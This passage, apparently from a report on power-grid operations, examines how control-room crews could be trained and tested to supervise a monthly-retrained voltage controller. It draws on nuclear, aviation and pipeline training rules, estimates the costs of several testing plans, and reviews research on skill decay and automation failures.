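The company might not have to update the simulator for every version. The 2022 draft lets an owner train operators of several plants on one simulator if it can show that differences in the plants' design, procedures, controls and operating characteristics are too small to cause negative training. Engineers could make the same case for two versions of a controller, as long as they compared how the versions behave as well as their screens.

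### What grid and pipeline simulators can do

Grid companies already train operators on dispatcher training simulators, which typically combine a model of the grid with a copy of the control-room software. An instructor can disconnect a line or a generator, or make a measurement fail, and the trainees see the results on their usual screens. Pipeline simulators work similarly, using a hydraulic model to calculate how pressure and flow change after an operator starts a pump or closes a valve.

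A learned controller that reads measurements and sends commands through the control-room software could connect to such a simulator in much the same way. The slow voltage drop in the earlier examples would be easy to simulate. Faster events may be harder, because many grid simulators calculate a series of steady states and leave out what happens within a second or two of a fault. Neither NERC's training standard nor the US pipeline control-room rule sets a deadline for updating a simulator.

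A realistic test would also include the rest of the control room's work, because a failed controller would be much too easy to notice if nothing else were happening. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) list 14 kinds of systems and tools that US grid operators rely on. They found few links between these, so operators have to combine the results themselves. During an event, operators often work on several tasks with different deadlines, and a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms.

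### How often nuclear operators train

To stay qualified under 10 CFR 55.59, part of eCFR's *Licenses*, nuclear operators must complete consecutive training programmes of up to two years each and pass a written examination and an annual operating test. They practise some events every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and others every two years, such as the malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction.

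If the controller were retrained monthly, an operator who practised a loss of power once a year would practise it with only one of that year's 12 versions. The regulation also requires operators to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures, but it does not require them to practise each change. A written notice about a retrained controller might be enough to meet this requirement.

To keep a licence active, operators must also work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts in the control room each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. These rules don't require time with any particular version of the automation, so an operator could work five 12-hour shifts in January and stay qualified through March without having supervised the versions installed in February and March.

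Under the current rules, the NRC can approve a programme based on a systems approach to training, in which the owner analyses operators' jobs to work out what they need to learn. Such a programme could include a short monthly session on the controller. The intervals may also change, since gHale lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the aims of the NRC's proposed overhaul.

### Matching the training to the change

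Airline pilots often fly several versions of one aircraft type. The FAA uses Advisory Circular 120-53 to decide how much extra training each version requires, grading the differences from level A, which pilots can learn by reading, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The circular sets separate levels for training pilots, for checking what they have learned, and for how recently they must have practised.

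A grid company could use a similar scale. The changes in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | How pilots learn the difference | Comparable change to the voltage controller |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read a bulletin or a revised page of the manual | It acts at 0.981 instead of 0.98 |
| B | Take a computer-based lesson or attend a lecture | It sometimes uses a different generator first |
| C | Practise on a device that reproduces one system | One of its alarms changes meaning |
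| D | Practise complete manoeuvres on a training device | It acts later, so crews have less time to take over |
| E | Practise in a full flight simulator or the aircraft | It gains the power to disconnect customers |

This scale would determine how crews learn about a change, while the three levels of testing described earlier would show whether they can cope with it. A bulletin would be enough for many monthly updates.

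The grade can only be as accurate as the description of the change, as the FAA's reliance on an outdated account of MCAS showed. A company should therefore grade the change by comparing what the old and new versions do, not from the engineers' summary of what they meant to change.

Small differences also add up for operators who have been away. An operator who returns after three months has missed three updates. Each may have needed only a bulletin, but together they could have shortened the warning of a failed controller by several minutes. The company should compare the current version with the last one that operator supervised and train the operator on the whole difference.

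### The cost of testing after every update

Suppose the company gave all eight crews two days of testing after each of the year's 12 updates. This would take

$$8 \times 2 \times 12 = 192 \text{ crew-days a year}.$$

Each crew would spend 24 days a year being tested, compared with about 91 twelve-hour shifts in the control room. Testing would occupy a single simulator for about three-quarters of the year's working days, leaving little time for teaching. Each round of tests would last 16 working days. If a new version had to wait until all eight crews had passed, it would go into service more than three weeks after its training ended, about when the next version was due.

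There are three simple ways to reduce the burden. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that an average update affects a quarter of the scenarios, so a test takes half a day.

| Testing plan | Crew-days a year | Average days per crew |
|---|---|---|
| All eight crews, every update | 192 | 24 |
| Two crews, every update | 48 | 6 |
| All eight crews, one combined update each quarter | 64 | 8 |
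| All eight crews, every update, only the affected scenarios | 48 | 6 |

Testing two crews takes little effort and can reveal a serious problem, such as a confusing new version, but it is weak evidence of safety. Two successes rule out only failure rates above 78 percent, by the same calculation that gave 31 percent for eight crews. If three crews in ten would fail, both tested crews would still pass 49 percent of the time. The other six crews would also get no practice with the new version.

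Quarterly updates would give all the crews a full test and about 270 hours on duty with each version instead of 90. But the controller would work with data up to two months older, and each update would probably change more. That may be a good trade on a grid that changes slowly, but it would be a poor one in a year when many new solar parks were connecting.

Testing only the affected scenarios preserves the monthly schedule and reaches every crew. Nuclear practice offers some support for this, since NRC staff agreed with a commenter that adding a second containment pressure indicator to a simulator should not require verification in a variety of scenarios. But the possible effects of an extra indicator are easy to identify. With a retrained policy, engineers have to run the old and new versions through every scenario to find the affected ones, and a poor comparison would leave crews untested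 in scenarios where the controller had changed.

The company can save more crew time by matching the amount of testing to the size of each change. Suppose that in one year eight updates need only a briefing, three need a half-day targeted test and one needs a full two-day validation. For eight crews, the tests take $8 \times (3 \times 0.5 + 2) = 28$ crew-days. An hour's briefing for every crew at every update adds 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour days. The total is 40 crew-days, about a fifth of the original burden, and most of the saving comes from engineers comparing versions overnight.

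A year of large changes would cost much more. If such years kept happening, the company would have good reason to retrain less often or keep each version closer to the last.

### Skills that fade

Crews need practice even if the controller never changes. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that grid operators must stay competent at some tasks they may never perform in their careers. Nuclear operators have a similar problem. According to a foreword to ANSI/ANS-3.5 from the American Nuclear Society, plants now run so steadily that operators get less experience from them, so the simulator has to provide it.

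*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, a typical person would then do about as well as someone at the 8th percentile just after training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

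The same pattern appears among professionals. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A crew supervising a voltage controller may likewise become slow to recognise that a capacitor bank is needed, while still remembering how to switch it in.

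Regular practice can slow this kind of decline, but it won't help operators keep up with a retrained controller unless the simulator runs the current version. An operator who practises every month with last year's version becomes quicker and more confident in expecting behaviour that the controller no longer shows.

### Practising failures

Letting operators experience an automation failure has more effect than telling them that one can happen. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people supervise a simulated life-support system using software that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that these could occur. Those who had experienced them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but the researchers concluded that such training might not completely remove the risk of overreliance.

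It also helps if trainees don't know what is coming. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) taught 20 pilots to handle control problems in an unfamiliar aircraft model. Half practised in a predictable order, and half practised in varied, unpredictable scenarios. The second group took longer to identify failures during practice but did better in a later surprise test. Both experiments were small, and neither involved a controller that changed between sessions, but they suggest that a company should hide failures among ordinary exercises and include some sessions in which the controller works perfectly.

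### Should crews learn each version or how the controller varies?

If varied practice prepares people for surprises, crews might not need to learn every version of the controller. The company could train them on a dozen past versions in random order to teach them which features stay the same, which ones change, and how to check. Crews would be less likely to assume that one version's behavior is permanent. This would also cost less, because the company would not need a new course every month.

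The trouble is that a crew prepared for anything has a hard time recognising a failure. Suppose half of the versions act at 0.98 and half at 0.96, and a crew does not know which one is running. Voltage has fallen to 0.97 and the controller has done nothing. If the chance that it had failed was 1 percent beforehand, it is now

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 2 \text{ percent}.$$

The crew would have little reason to step in and would have to wait until 0.96, when only five minutes would be left. A crew that knew the current version acts at 0.98 would already be sure that the controller had failed, and would have had 15 minutes' warning.

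General training therefore works best if the company also limits how much the controller may vary. If every version had to act somewhere between 0.976 and 0.98, a crew that knew only this range could safely wait until 0.976 and still have 13 minutes. Losing two minutes might be acceptable if the crew no longer had to learn a new number every month. For features that vary more widely, the crew needs the current value, preferably on the screen rather than in a three-week-old bulletin.

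Past versions are also an imperfect guide to future ones. A crew that had trained on twelve versions that differed only in timing would not be prepared for a thirteenth that used different equipment.

To test how far the general training carries over, the company could train crews on the first nine versions and test them on the next three without prior practice, giving them only the briefing they would receive in service. If the crews did well, the company would have direct evidence that they could handle new versions of a similar kind. It should still compare each later version with all 12, because the result would be weak evidence about a version that differed from them in a new way.
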